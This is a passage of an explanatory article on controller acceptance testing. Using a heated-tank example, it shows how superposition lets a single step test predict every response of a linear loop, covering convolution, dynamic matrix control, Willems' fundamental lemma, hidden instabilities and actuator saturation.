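# Why a few step tests suffice for linear controllers but not for learned nonlinear policies

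## What a step test is and what it is asked to prove

A step test is a common way of checking an automatic controller. An engineer abruptly changes one input, usually the value the controller has to hold, keeps the change in place and records the response. If the measurement moves promptly to its new value and stays there, the controller passes. Owners and regulators accept heating plants, chemical processes and power stations partly because they pass such tests, and the plants then run for years in conditions that nobody tested. Mathematics supports relying on a few tests in this way when both the controller and the plant are linear. Engineers now also train neural networks as controllers, and the same tests show much less about how these will behave in untested conditions.

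### A heated tank

In a heated water tank, cold water flows in, an electric heater warms it, and warm water flows out. A thermometer measures the temperature in the tank. A controller compares this reading with the temperature the operator wants and sets the heater power. As the water warms, the reading changes, and the controller computes a new power from it. A plant (here the tank and its heater) and its controller form a closed loop when the measured output influences the next control action.

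*Empirical Process Control*, a tutorial from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives the usual terms. The temperature is the process variable, or measured variable, and the setpoint is the value at which the controller should hold it. The controller sends its output to a control element, or actuator, which in the tank is the heater. Anything else that affects the temperature, such as a change in the incoming water, is a disturbance, or load.

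Suppose that the inlet water is at 20 °C, that it replaces a tenth of the tank's contents every minute, and that each percent of heater power adds 0.08 °C per minute. Writing T(k) for the temperature at minute k and u(k) for the heater power in percent,

T(k+1) = T(k) + 0.1 × (20 − T(k)) + 0.08 × u(k)

At 50 percent power the heater adds 4 °C a minute, and at 60 °C the inflow removes 4 °C a minute, so the tank stays at 60 °C. A steady condition like this, defined by the setpoint, load, feed and so on, is called an operating point. The operating envelope is the full range of conditions under which the controller may run. For the tank, it might cover setpoints from 40 to 80 °C and inlet temperatures from 10 °C in winter to 25 °C in summer, with the flow fixed.

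### Fixed gains and learned policies

The standard industrial controller is the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. It starts from the power that would hold the plant steady and adds three corrections: one proportional to the present error (setpoint minus measurement), one proportional to the sum of past errors, and one proportional to the error's rate of change. Three fixed numbers, the gains, set the size of the corrections. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, note that most controllers in the chemical industry are PID controllers and that most of those drop the rate-of-change term. A practical reason they give for its success is that most chemical plants run at or near a steady state, where a linear model usually describes even a nonlinear plant well enough.

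A controller for the tank, with e(k) for the error at minute k, could be

u(k) = 50 + 2.5 × e(k) + 0.25 × (e(0) + … + e(k−1))

One degree of present error adds 2.5 percent of heater power whether the water is at 45 °C or 75 °C.

A policy here is a learned function, usually a neural network, that maps measurements, and sometimes their history, to control actions. For the tank, the inputs would be the temperature and the setpoint, and the output would be a heater power. Engineers obtain such networks in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries out actions, mostly on a simulated plant, and adjusts the network to reduce a penalty accumulated over time. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a process whose state is a temperature and a concentration, whose actions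 are changes in coolant flow or reactant feed, and whose penalty grows with the distance from a target. In imitation, the network learns to reproduce the actions of an existing controller. That controller is often model predictive control, which solves an optimization problem at every sampling instant and can be too slow for the plant. A trained network returns an approximate answer almost at once.

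After training, the network's weights normally stay fixed, as PID gains do, but its response to one degree of error can vary with the measured state. In a hybrid design by Brandner and Lucia, a trained network chooses the gains and setpoints of PID controllers according to the plant's current state, so the gains are no longer constant.

Bloor and colleagues point out that process engineers still need guarantees that the closed loop will be stable and track its setpoint without lasting error, and that standard reinforcement learning does not inherently address either requirement. Someone therefore has to check the trained policy, and the step test is the check that plant engineers already know how to run.

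### What the test records

The tank is steady at 60 °C under the PID controller above, and at minute 0 the setpoint rises to 65 °C. The error jumps to 5 °C and the heater from 50 to 62.5 percent. The water reaches 61 °C after one minute, 61.8 °C after two and 62.4 °C after three. The error shrinks by a fifth every minute, and the heater gradually falls to 56.25 percent, the level needed to hold 65 °C. Parisini (2021) writes in *Industrial Control* that the step response of a stable system describes how it moves "from an equilibrium to another".

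Engineers condense the recorded curve into a few numbers. A University of Illinois lecture, *Time Domain Performance*, puts stability at the head of its list, sensibly, because the other measures mean little if the curve never comes to rest. Four more do most of the work:

- Rise time is how long the response takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual change.
- Overshoot is how far the peak goes beyond the final value. *Step response specifications*, a chapter of an online textbook, expresses it as a percentage of the final value, which for the tank means a percentage of the total change.
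- Settling time is how long the response takes to come within a narrow band, commonly 2 or 5 percent, around the final value. The course notes *Design Criteria* add a necessary condition: it must also remain there.
- Remaining error is the gap between setpoint and measurement that persists after everything has settled.

The tank example shows how improving one measure can worsen another. Each row below gives the result of the same step from 60 to 65 °C. The gain on the present error is 2.5 in every row, and the gain on the accumulated error changes from row to row.

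| Gain on accumulated error | Rise time | Overshoot | Settling time (2%) | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 min | none | 11 min | 1.7 °C |
| 0.25 | 10 min | none | 18 min | none |
| 1 | 4 min | 30% | 26 min | none |

With no accumulated term, only a lasting error can keep the heater above 50 percent, so the water levels off at 63.3 °C. With a gain of 1, the temperature climbs fastest but overshoots, peaking at 66.5 °C at minute 9. It then falls, enters the 2 percent band at minute 16, drops below it a minute later and returns to stay at minute 26. A tester who took the first entry as the settling time would have recorded a value ten minutes too short.

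The middle row shows the simplest response, a plain exponential approach. Its time constant is the time in which the error falls to roughly 37 percent of its starting value. Rowell (2008), in lecture notes for an MIT course, shows that the settling time to 98 percent is about four time constants and the rise time about 2.2. The tank's loop has a time constant of about 4.5 minutes, which gives the 18 and 10 minutes in the table.

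A tester can also step the load. If the inlet water suddenly cools from 20 to 15 °C while the setpoint stays at 60 °C, the tank temperature under the same middle-row controller drops by a little over 1.3 °C and takes nearly 40 minutes to return to within a tenth of a degree of the setpoint. After the setpoint step, it took only 18 minutes to get that close. The two steps enter the loop at different places, so a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. Stepping the actuator with the controller switched off shows how the plant responds on its own. In this tank, ten percent more heater power would eventually raise the temperature by 8 °C. Engineers use such records mainly to choose the gains.

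### How a test becomes an approval

Written acceptance procedures use these measures loosely. The Unified Facilities Guide Specifications (UFGS) are template contract texts for United States military construction. An older one includes a *Functional Performance Test Checklist* for heating and air-conditioning controls. The contractor changes an air or water temperature setpoint by 10 °F (5.6 °C), or a pressure setpoint by 10 percent, and then watches the system for ten minutes. The system fails if it is unstable or shows "excessive hunting", meaning that it keeps swinging around the setpoint. Another older UFGS text requires each loop to respond to setpoint changes and stabilize within three minutes.

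Ten minutes may be long enough to test an air duct, but it would be too short for the tank. With the accumulated-error gain at 1, the water at minute 10 is still more than 1.4 °C above its setpoint and has barely started to fall, so an observer who left then could not tell whether the swing would die out.

Power systems have their own step tests. NESO, Britain's national electricity system operator, maintains a rulebook called the Grid Code. Under an earlier edition, testers check voltage control at sites such as wind farms by applying steps of 1 and 2 percent, up and down, to the voltage setpoint and holding each for ten seconds. They schedule the tests for when at least 95 percent of the generating units are in service and the forecast allows at least 65 percent of maximum output. That edition states that the full set of tests for such a site "will normally be sufficient to demonstrate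 compliance", although the operator may demand more if other information casts doubt on the result. For conventional power stations, it spreads frequency-response tests over six load points, from the minimum regulating level to the maximum export limit, so it evidently does not treat one operating point as always representative of the others.

Approval usually doesn't rest on step tests alone. Under the Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG) guide specification for industrial process control, the contractor first tunes every loop and submits logs showing stable control, with readings every minute for some hours and every half hour for a day. A witnessed performance test follows, then an endurance test that runs around the clock for a number of days set by the designer. These stages widen the range of conditions observed, but they still cover only the conditions that occur during logging.

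Commissioning paperwork shows the mismatch between a test's evidence and its verdict. UFGS's *Commissioning of Mechanical and Plumbing Systems* (2023) requires the test checklist to record the date, the start and end times, the outdoor air conditions, and the expected response and a pass or fail for each item. The checklist must end with a clear recommendation that the government should or should not approve the system. The approval covers the system's working life but relies on observations from one afternoon, although the specification separately provides for seasonal and full-load tests where the season or load would make a difference.

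### From the tested conditions to the rest

Suppose the tank has passed its step test from 60 to 65 °C with inlet water at 20 °C. Its operating envelope also includes setpoints of 42 and 78 °C, steps of one degree and of fifteen, winter inlet water at 10 °C, and all of these in combination or in quick succession. There are too many conditions to test them all. Even a coarse program that moved the tank between every pair of nine setpoints, in both directions, at four inlet temperatures would need 288 tests. At half an hour each, these would take six days of continuous testing and still leave the conditions between the grid points untested.

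So a few observations have to support a claim about many untested conditions, and the recorded curve alone cannot justify that claim. A neural network could match the PID controller exactly between 60 and 65 °C and behave quite differently at 75 °C. Step tests within that lower range would produce identical records for both controllers, and an inspector who had only the records could not tell which one was running the heater. Extending the results to untested conditions requires knowledge about the loop itself.

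If a loop is linear and behaves the same at all times, a clean step test of an input determines the response to every other size and pattern of that input. This follows from superposition, which means that the response to a weighted sum of inputs is the same weighted sum of the separate responses. A nonlinear policy has no comparable property, so unless engineers know something more about the policy and the plant, a passed step test supports claims only about conditions near those of the test.

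## How superposition turns one step response into every response

If a control loop has three particular properties, an engineer can measure its response to one input and calculate its response to any other. Measuring every response would be impossible, because the number of possible setpoint schedules is unlimited. Heeger gives a similar example in *Linear Systems Theory*, where he notes that a look-up table of the ear's response to every possible sound would take forever to build.

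### Homogeneity, additivity and time invariance

The heated tank can illustrate all three.

- Homogeneity means that multiplying the input by a number multiplies the output by the same number. If a 5 °C rise in the setpoint warms the water by 1 °C in the first minute, a 10 °C rise warms it by 2 °C.
- Additivity means that the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each alone. If the setpoint rises while the inlet water cools, the temperature follows the sum of the two curves that these changes would have produced separately.
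- Time invariance means that delaying the input delays the output by the same amount and changes nothing else. A test on Tuesday gives Monday's curve.

Superposition combines homogeneity and additivity. A system can have superposition without time invariance, or time invariance without superposition, as two examples in the lecture notes *Linear systems* show. A rocket in empty space obeys superposition, but the same thrust accelerates it more later in the flight, after burning fuel has made it lighter. A pendulum responds to the same push in the same way on any day, but doubling the push does not exactly double the swing, because gravity pulls the pendulum back in proportion to the sine of its angle.

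Superposition holds for the tank when the engineer measures power and temperature as changes from a steady condition. In absolute values, the tank fails homogeneity because doubling the power from 50 to 100 percent raises the settled temperature from 60 °C to 100 °C, not 120 °C. With no heating, the water would sit at the inlet temperature of 20 °C, whereas a strictly linear system gives zero output for zero input. *Linear systems* uses "affine" for a straight-line relation with such an offset. Starting from 50 percent power and 60 °C, adding 25 percentage points of power eventually raises the temperature by 20 °C, and adding 50 points raises it by 40 °C. The engineer uses superposition to combine such changes, then adds the starting values back.

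A closed loop obeys superposition if its plant and controller both do. Each history of the loop consists of setpoints, heater settings and temperatures. If we add any two possible histories sample by sample, the sum satisfies the equations of both the plant and the controller, so the loop could have produced it too. This argument fails if the controller does not obey superposition, even if the plant is linear.

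### A loop small enough to compute by hand

The tank's controller keeps a running sum of past errors, which makes hand calculation tedious. A simpler loop has the plant

y(k+1) = 0.8 × y(k) + 0.2 × u(k)

Here y is the water temperature at sample k, and u is the heater setting, expressed as the temperature at which that setting would eventually hold the water. In each sampling interval the water closes a fifth of the gap between its present temperature and u. The controller is

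u(k) = r(k) + 2 × (r(k) − y(k))

where r is the setpoint. It starts from the setting that would hold the setpoint and adds two degrees for every degree of error. Putting the controller's formula into the plant's gives the closed loop:

y(k+1) = 0.4 × y(k) + 0.6 × r(k)

While the setpoint stays constant, the error shrinks to 0.4 times its previous value at every sample.

For the step test, the loop is steady at 40 °C when the setpoint rises to 50 °C at sample 0. The heater setting jumps from 40 to 70, and the next three temperatures are 46, 48.4 and 49.36 °C. Subtracting the starting temperature and dividing by the size of the step gives the unit step response, which is the response to a setpoint rise of one degree. Writing s(n) for its value n samples after the step,

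s(1) = 0.6, s(2) = 0.84, s(3) = 0.936

and in general s(n) = 1 − 0.4ⁿ. The tester does not need this formula. The recorded values are enough for everything that follows.

### From one step to any schedule

An operator may schedule many setpoint changes, up and down, at different times. Let Δr(j) = r(j) − r(j−1) be the change in setpoint at sample j.

1. Split the schedule into its changes. Each change, once made, stays in force until another is added to it, so the schedule equals its starting value plus a pile of steps, one of size Δr(j) beginning at each sample j.
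2. By time invariance, a one-degree step that begins at sample j produces the recorded curve j samples late. Its effect at sample k is s(k−j).
3. By homogeneity, a step of size Δr(j) produces Δr(j) times as much.
4. By additivity, the effects of all the steps add up.

For a loop that starts at rest at the temperature y(0), the result is

y(k) = y(0) + s(k) × Δr(0) + s(k−1) × Δr(1) + … + s(1) × Δr(k−1)

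Every symbol on the right is either a number from the one recorded test or a change the operator chooses. Astrom (2006) derives the continuous-time version the same way in *Linear Systems*, treating an input with jumps as a combination of steps and adding up the step responses.

Suppose an untested schedule raises the setpoint from 40 to 50 °C, then lowers it to 45 °C two samples later. This schedule consists of a +10 °C step at sample 0 and a −5 °C step at sample 2.

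| Sample | Effect of the +10 step | Effect of the −5 step | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 46 °C |
| 2 | 8.4 | 0 | 48.4 °C |
| 3 | 9.36 | −3 | 46.36 °C |
| 4 | 9.744 | −4.2 | 45.544 °C |

Running the loop's equation directly gives the same values. At sample 2 the water is at 48.4 °C and the setpoint has just become 45 °C, so the next temperature is 0.4 × 48.4 + 0.6 × 45 = 46.36 °C.

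The method also predicts the heater settings. In the original test, the settings at samples 0, 1 and 2 were 70, 58 and 53.2. Dividing their rise above the starting value of 40 by the 10-degree step gives 3, 1.8 and 1.32 per degree. For the new schedule, the predicted setting at sample 2 is therefore 40 + 10 × 1.32 − 5 × 3 = 38.2. The controller's formula gives the same value: 45 + 2 × (45 − 48.4) = 38.2.

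For a single step, the formula has only one term, so a different size, direction or starting setpoint can change only the scale and offset of the response curve.

| Setpoint change | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50 °C | 46 | 48.4 | 49.36 |
| 40 to 41 °C | 40.6 | 40.84 | 40.936 |
| 70 to 55 °C | 61 | 57.4 | 55.96 |
| 42 to 78 °C | 63.6 | 72.24 | 75.696 |

In every row the water has covered 60, 84 and 93.6 percent of the change. Rise time, settling time and percentage overshoot are therefore the same for every step, and an engineer can measure them once for the whole range. Quantities measured in degrees grow in proportion to the step, so the version of the tank controller that overshot a 5 °C step by 1.5 °C would overshoot a 10 °C step by 3 °C.

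Superposition makes it unnecessary to run all 288 tests of the tank's setpoints and inlet temperatures. A constant inlet temperature changes only the heater power needed to hold the tank at a steady temperature, so all 288 response curves are scaled and shifted copies of one. This holds as long as the heater stays between zero and full power, but the largest steps would require power outside that range.

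### Impulses and convolution

Textbooks more often state the result in terms of the impulse response, which is the output after an input that lasts for a single sample. A one-sample pulse is a step up followed by an equal step down one sample later, so its response is the step response minus a copy of itself delayed by one sample:

h(n) = s(n) − s(n−1)

For the small loop, h(1) = 0.6, h(2) = 0.24 and h(3) = 0.096, each value 0.4 times the one before. Summing the impulse response sample by sample gives back the step response, so the two curves contain the same information.

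Grouping the earlier formula by setpoint values instead of setpoint changes gives, with all quantities as deviations from the starting condition,

y(k) = h(1) × r(k−1) + h(2) × r(k−2) + … + h(k) × r(0)

This operation, called convolution, multiplies each past input by a weight that depends only on how long ago the input acted, then adds the products. For the untested schedule, the setpoint deviations at samples 0, 1 and 2 are 10, 10 and 5, so the deviation at sample 3 is 0.6 × 5 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.096 × 10 = 6.36 °C, as before. As the pulses narrow toward continuous time, the sum becomes an integral, and Astrom shows that the weight becomes the derivative of the step response.

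The weights from one short test can establish temperature limits that hold for every setpoint schedule. In the small loop, the weights are all positive and add up to 1, so the temperature is always a weighted average of past setpoints. If the loop starts at rest between 40 and 80 °C and the setpoint stays in that range, the temperature does too, whatever the order and timing of the changes.

One recorded step is enough to calculate a linear system's response to any other input, but an engineer who finds the step response acceptable may not accept the others. *Standard Time Inputs*, a chapter of an online control textbook, uses superposition to extend adequate results on a few standard inputs to every other input, which does not always hold. The tank controller with the large accumulated-error gain has an impulse response that is positive for nine minutes, negative for the next twelve, and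 keeps alternating in ever smaller swings. The worst schedule raises the setpoint wherever the weight is positive and lowers it wherever the weight is negative. The deviation is then the size of the setpoint moves times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and that sum is about 1.79 for this tank. Setpoint moves of no more than 5 °C either side of 60 °C can therefore push the water almost 9 °C away from 60, although it peaked only 6.5 °C above 60 after the single 5 °C step.

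### When the test does not start from rest

The formulas so far assume that the loop was steady before the input changed. If it was not, the output has a second part, which the loop would have produced from its starting state even with no change of input. Repeated use of the small loop's equation shows both parts:

y(k) = 0.4ᵏ × y(0) + 0.6 × (r(k−1) + 0.4 × r(k−2) + … + 0.4ᵏ⁻¹ × r(0))

The first term depends only on the starting temperature, and the rest depend only on the setpoints. Astrom proves the same split for linear systems of any size and shows that the part due to the starting state also obeys superposition, so doubling the initial deviation doubles the whole resulting curve.

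A tester who ignores the loop's starting state can get the step response wrong. Suppose the water is at 43 °C, still cooling towards a setpoint of 40 °C, when the setpoint jumps to 50 °C. The leftover 3 °C adds 1.2, 0.48 and 0.192 °C to the next three readings, which become 47.2, 48.88 and 49.552 °C. A tester who assumed the loop was at rest at 40 °C would calculate a unit step response of 0.72, 0.888 and 0.955 instead of 0.6, 0.84 and 0.936, and every prediction from those numbers would be wrong. The tester can avoid this error by letting the loop settle before the step, or by subtracting the effect of the starting state if that state and how it fades are known.

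### Step responses at work in refineries

Oil refineries have used this arithmetic for half a century in dynamic matrix control (DMC), an early form of model predictive control whose plant model is a list of step-response values. *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (Skogestad and Adams, 2025) reproduces a 1969 letter in which the Shell engineer Charles Cutler proposed a doctoral project and built up the method in much the same order as the derivation above. Cutler first drew the response to a unit change, then a response twice as high for a two-unit change, the sum of the responses to several variables, and finally a unit increase followed one interval later by a unit decrease. He wrote that the later moves needed no new measurements because "the dynamic matrix repeats itself".

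The small loop's plant shows what that means. Its own unit step response, with the controller switched off, is 0.2, 0.36, 0.488 and so on. During the test from 40 to 50 °C, the heater setting moved by +30, then −12, then −4.8. Each move adds its own delayed copy of the step response:

y(1) − 40 = 0.2 × 30 = 6

y(2) − 40 = 0.36 × 30 + 0.2 × (−12) = 8.4

y(3) − 40 = 0.488 × 30 + 0.36 × (−12) + 0.2 × (−4.8) = 9.36

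The coefficients form the dynamic matrix, in which every column holds the same step response, shifted down one row from the column before it. Here the matrix, built from a test of the plant alone, reproduces the closed-loop record.

A controller uses these equations in reverse, solving for the heater moves that would produce the target temperatures. *Model Predictive Control* (Seborg et al., 2011) gives a version with a single move, which is the required change divided by the coefficient for the target sample. To bring the small plant from 40 to 50 °C three samples ahead, the move is 10 / 0.488, or about 20.5. Full DMC finds several future moves at once by least squares, applies only the first, takes a new measurement and solves again. *Model Predictive Control* gives 30 to 120 as the usual number of coefficients for each pair of input and output. Its example of a distillation column, with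 three inputs and four outputs, has twelve step curves of two hours each.

Cutler got the chance to try the idea in 1973, when a strike left staff running Shell's New Orleans refinery. By then he was process manager of its catalytic cracking department, and he wrote the program during three or four months locked in the plant. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, credit engineers at Shell Oil with developing the method, but Skogestad and Adams argue from the letter that Cutler alone deserves the credit. By 1999, vendors had told Qin and Badgwell of more than 4,500 applications of linear predictive control, including DMC. According to Skogestad and Adams, most of the world's larger refineries still use the original DMC formulation extensively.

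Measuring the coefficients takes far longer than the theory implies. Qin and Badgwell describe plant tests that run 24 hours a day for 5 to 15 days, in which engineers step each input 8 to 15 times. Most identification software of the time moved one or a few inputs while holding the others steady, which Qin and Badgwell call valid as long as "the process is assumed linear and superposition works". Zhu (2002), in *New Developments in Industrial MPC Identification*, gives 15 to 20 days for a large unit such as a crude oil distillation unit, and says a traditional test can take several weeks.

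One clean step would be enough in principle, but a refinery test is never clean, because feed and weather vary during it and their effects mix with the response. Zhu's rule of thumb is that halving the model's error takes either test signals twice as large or a test four times as long. Larger signals help because the plant's response grows with them and the disturbances do not, but operators will tolerate only limited disruption to production. Zhu also criticises steps for exciting a plant's faster behaviour too weakly, and reports that moving many inputs at once in an irregular, automatically generated pattern cuts the test of a crude unit to five days.

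The success of DMC is good evidence that superposition works well enough near a refinery's usual operating conditions. It is weaker evidence that the plants are linear, because the controller corrects its predictions. At every sample, it shifts all later predictions by the difference between the latest measurement and its predicted value. Seborg and colleagues tried this with a deliberately wrong model, with a gain of 4 instead of 5 and a time constant of 20 minutes instead of 15, and the corrected predictions were much more accurate than the uncorrected ones. Qin and Badgwell warn that models fitted only to test data generally cannot predict a process accurately beyond the range of that data.

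### Any sufficiently varied record will do

A step is convenient, but other inputs can also reveal a whole linear system. In *A note on persistency of excitation* (2005), Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues proved a general theorem that control engineers now call the fundamental lemma. A window is a stretch of L consecutive samples of both inputs and outputs. Under certain conditions, every window the system could produce is a weighted sum of windows from one existing record.

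The step test of the small loop is such a record if the tester began logging two samples before the step. The setpoints were then 40, 40, 50, 50 and 50 °C, and the temperatures were 40, 40, 40, 46 and 48.4 °C. Cutting this record into two-sample windows and dropping the first, in which nothing happens, leaves three. Their values are given in degrees above 40 °C.

| Window | Setpoints | Temperatures |
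|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |
| B | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| C | 10, 10 | 6, 8.4 |

In the untested schedule, the setpoint is 5 °C above 40 °C at samples 2 and 3, and the temperature at sample 2 is 8.4 °C above 40 °C. Subtracting 0.9 times window B from 1.4 times window C matches these three known values. The same combination gives the unknown temperature at sample 3 as 1.4 × 8.4 − 0.9 × 6 = 6.36 °C above 40 °C, which is again 46.36 °C. This calculation did not use an equation for the plant or the controller, or even a unit step response.

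The theorem has three conditions. The system must be linear and time-invariant. It must also be controllable, which means that suitable inputs can steer it from any past behaviour to any future behaviour it is capable of, given enough time. Adding a second tank with no connection to the heater would break this condition, and no setpoint record could show how that tank cools. Finally, the input must be persistently exciting of order L + n, where n is the number of quantities that make up the system's state. For the small loop, n is 1 because its state is just its temperature.

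Persistent excitation makes "varied enough" precise. An input record is persistently exciting of order K if no fixed set of K weights, other than all zeros, gives a weighted sum of zero for every run of K consecutive values. A setpoint that never moves is not persistently exciting of order 2, because the weights 1 and −1 cancel any two neighbouring values. The step record 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 is persistently exciting of order 3. Its first run is 0, 0, 10, so the third weight must be zero. The next run, 0, 10, 10, then forces the second weight to be zero, and the last run, 10, 10, 10, forces the first to be zero. The theorem requires order 3 here, with L = 2 and n = 1.

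Willems and colleagues call it somewhat surprising that the input has to be varied over stretches longer than the windows. The extra n samples separate the effect of the input from the effect of each window's starting state. The proof in *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (van Waarde, De Persis and colleagues, 2020) supposes that some weighted combination of the starting state and the L inputs is zero in every recorded window. The system's equation turns this relation into n + 1 relations over longer windows, but because the input is varied over the extra n samples, at most n of these relations can be independent. The weights on the inputs must then all be zero, and controllability makes the weights on the state zero as well. The recorded windows therefore cover every combination of starting state and input.

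Van Waarde and colleagues extend the theorem from one unbroken record to several short ones whose inputs are varied enough when taken together, even if no single record's inputs are. In one example, they take a 20-sample record with missing values, keep the three intact pieces, and use them to calculate the system's response to an impulse that nobody had applied. Several brief tests on different days can therefore replace one long test if the loop has not changed in between.

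Testers cannot relax the requirement on the input in general. In *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma*, Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025) call an input universal if it produces a sufficient record from every controllable system with n state variables, whatever the starting state. They prove that the universal inputs are exactly the persistently exciting ones of order n + L. With m input channels, such a record needs at least (n + L)(m + 1) − 1 samples. For the small loop and two-sample windows, this minimum is five, the length of the record above.

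An input below the required order can still be enough for a particular system. Shakouri and colleagues give such an example, with two state variables, in which three samples suffice for windows of length one. A tester can take advantage of this by choosing each input based on the outputs recorded so far, but the resulting experiment is tailored to that one system. The proof shows how to construct, for any input below the required order, a controllable system and a starting state that give an incomplete record. With a single input channel, almost every controllable system has such a starting state. The theorem assumes exact measurements, and Shakouri and colleagues leave universal inputs under noise to future work.

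For acceptance testing, the variety in a log therefore matters more than its length. A week of readings from the small loop at a constant 60 °C would repeat the same window thousands of times, so nobody could calculate the response to a new setpoint from it, whereas five samples around a single step are enough.

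## When a handful of tests is enough, and when a linear controller needs more

If the controller and the plant are both linear, superposition makes it possible to predict the response to any size or pattern of an input from one step test of that input. Each input needs its own test because it enters the loop at a different place, so a handful of tests is enough. Many plants that run under ordinary PID controllers are nonlinear, however, and a handful of tests is not enough for them.

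### Three entrances to a loop

The operator changes the setpoint, the inlet water changes temperature, and the thermometer adds noise (small random errors) to its readings. *Controller Design*, a textbook chapter on PID control, describes how each of these three outside influences affects the true value of the process variable, its measured value and the controller's output. In a linear loop, several of these nine relations share a formula. If the controller acts only on the error, four formulas cover all nine.

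Engineers write these formulas as transfer functions. A transfer function describes how a linear system turns one input into one output. With P for the plant and C for the controller, the four are

- PC/(1 + PC), the effect of the setpoint on the measurement
- P/(1 + PC), the effect of a load on the measurement
- C/(1 + PC), the effect of the setpoint on the controller output and, with the sign reversed, the effect of noise on it
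- 1/(1 + PC), the effect of noise on the measurement

*Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2019) calls these four transfer functions the Gang of Four. Some controllers treat the setpoint differently from the measurement, for instance by softening setpoint jumps before acting on them. Describing the loop then takes three more transfer functions, from the setpoint to the measurement, the controller output and the error, for a total of seven. *Controller Design* leaves out the one to the error and counts six.

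A tester can measure seven transfer functions in fewer than seven tests by logging several signals at once. For the tank, one setpoint step and one load step are enough if the log includes both the temperature and the heater power. A thermometer that reads one degree too high affects the heater exactly as a setpoint one degree lower would, so the setpoint test also gives the response to noise. If the controller treats the setpoint separately from the measurement, the tester also has to add a disturbance at the sensor. *Controller Design* shows all six of its responses in a single run with a setpoint step, a load step and some noise. According to the same chapter, most papers on control show only how the process variable follows the setpoint.

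Testers cannot always make the inlet water colder. In *Requirements*, Bernhardsson and Åström advise engineers to design equipment with access points for test signals. In the tank, subtracting 6.25 percentage points from the heater command has exactly the same effect on the water temperature as making the inlet water 5 °C colder.

Larger plants need one step for each separate input. A unit with three setpoints and two independent loads needs five steps, and the tester has to record every output during each one, because a change in one setpoint may disturb the other two controlled variables.

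### A perfect setpoint response from an unstable loop

Åström gives an example in which the setpoint test alone would approve a dangerous loop. Measuring time in minutes, the plant is

rate of change of y = y + u + d

where y is the measurement, u the controller output and d the load. Left alone, any deviation grows about 2.7 times larger every minute. The controller's output is the present error minus the accumulated error. In transfer functions, the plant is 1/(s − 1) and the controller (s − 1)/s. A factor (s − 1) in a denominator stands for a part of the response that grows as eᵗ, and (s + 1) for a part that fades as e⁻ᵗ.

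The product PC is 1/s, because the factor s − 1 cancels. The effect of the setpoint on the measurement is then 1/(s + 1), a plain exponential approach with no overshoot and no remaining error. The effect of a load is s/((s + 1)(s − 1)), which still contains the growing part. Unit steps from rest give these results:

| Step in | Recorded signal | Response | After 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | Measurement | 1 − e⁻ᵗ | 0.99 |
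| Setpoint | Controller output | −1 + 2e⁻ᵗ | −0.99 |
| Load | Controller output | −1 + e⁻ᵗ | −0.99 |
| Load | Measurement | (eᵗ − e⁻ᵗ)/2 | 74 |

Three of the four curves look normal. In the load test, the measurement diverges even though the controller output settles at −1, as if it had cancelled the load.

A short calculation shows where the growth hides. Let z be the accumulated error, so that z changes at the rate r − y, where r is the setpoint. Putting the controller's output, r − y − z, into the plant's equation gives a rate of change of r + d − z for y. Subtracting one rate from the other leaves

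rate of change of (y − z) = (y − z) + d

The setpoint no longer appears in the equation, so no setpoint schedule can start this growth, but any load will. The controller never corrects the growth because its output depends only on r and the sum y + z, in which the growing parts of y and z cancel.

Real equipment never cancels a factor exactly, so the instability eventually shows in the measurement, but a short test may still miss it. If the controller subtracts 0.99 times the accumulated error instead of all of it, a unit setpoint step brings the measurement to 0.999 after three minutes, 1.36 after five and almost 54 after ten. In a University of Alberta tutorial on a similar near-cancellation, the response also takes much longer to diverge but remains unstable.

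The tank contains a harmless version of the same effect. Without the controller, a temperature deviation in the tank shrinks by a tenth every minute. The ratio of the controller's two gains, 0.25 to 2.5, happens to cancel this slow decay from the setpoint response, leaving an error that shrinks by a fifth every minute. The slow decay still appears in the load response, as lecture slides from the Technion show for cancelled plant factors in general. This is why the tank took nearly 40 minutes to recover from colder inlet water but only 18 to follow a new setpoint.

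### What a step record can hide

Noise and valve dead band (the range of command changes that produce no movement) put a lower limit on the size of a useful step. In the trade-magazine interview *Model Predictive Control - Past, Present and Future*, the control engineer Greg McMillan recalls valves that did not respond to steps below 5 percent and noise that distorted plant responses below 1 percent. His rule of thumb is a step more than five times the dead band and large enough to produce a response five times the noise. *Automatic Tuning and Adaptation*, another textbook chapter on PID control, recommends keeping the step as small as possible, partly to keep the plant's behaviour linear, a precaution that a truly linear plant would not need.

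A step also contains little high-frequency content, because the amplitude of its components is inversely proportional to their frequency. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* compares two plants from a textbook by Åström and Murray, 100/(s + 1) and 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²). The second adds two lags, each with a time constant one fortieth of the main one. With the controller off, the two step responses never differ by more than 5 percent of their final value, and moderate noise would hide the difference. With a controller whose output equals the error, the first plant settles almost at once, but the second oscillates with growing amplitude.

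Two plants can also behave very differently without feedback and almost identically with it. Without feedback, the step response of 100/(s + 1) settles, while that of 100/(s − 1) grows without bound. Under the same simple controller, they settle at 0.99 and 1.01, at almost the same speed. *Control Theory Tutorial* plots both comparisons side by side. Åström advises comparing closed-loop responses, and preferring frequency responses to step responses. For acceptance, a step test of the plant alone is therefore a poor substitute for one with the controller running.

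### Where the plant breaks superposition

Everything so far requires the whole loop to obey superposition. The PID formula does, but the actuator, the plant and the sensor may not.

The tank's heater cannot exceed 100 percent power. With a gain of 1 on the accumulated error, by superposition, a step from 40 to 80 °C should produce eight times the response to the earlier 5 °C step, with the water passing 80 °C at minute 5 and peaking at 92 °C at minute 9. But the controller's output is 125 percent power at the start and 221 percent at minute 8, while the heater delivers only 100 percent. The water passes 80 °C shortly before minute 11. By then the accumulated error is so large that the heater stays at full power until minute 22, when the water reaches 94 °C. The water does not return to 80 °C until about minute 30.

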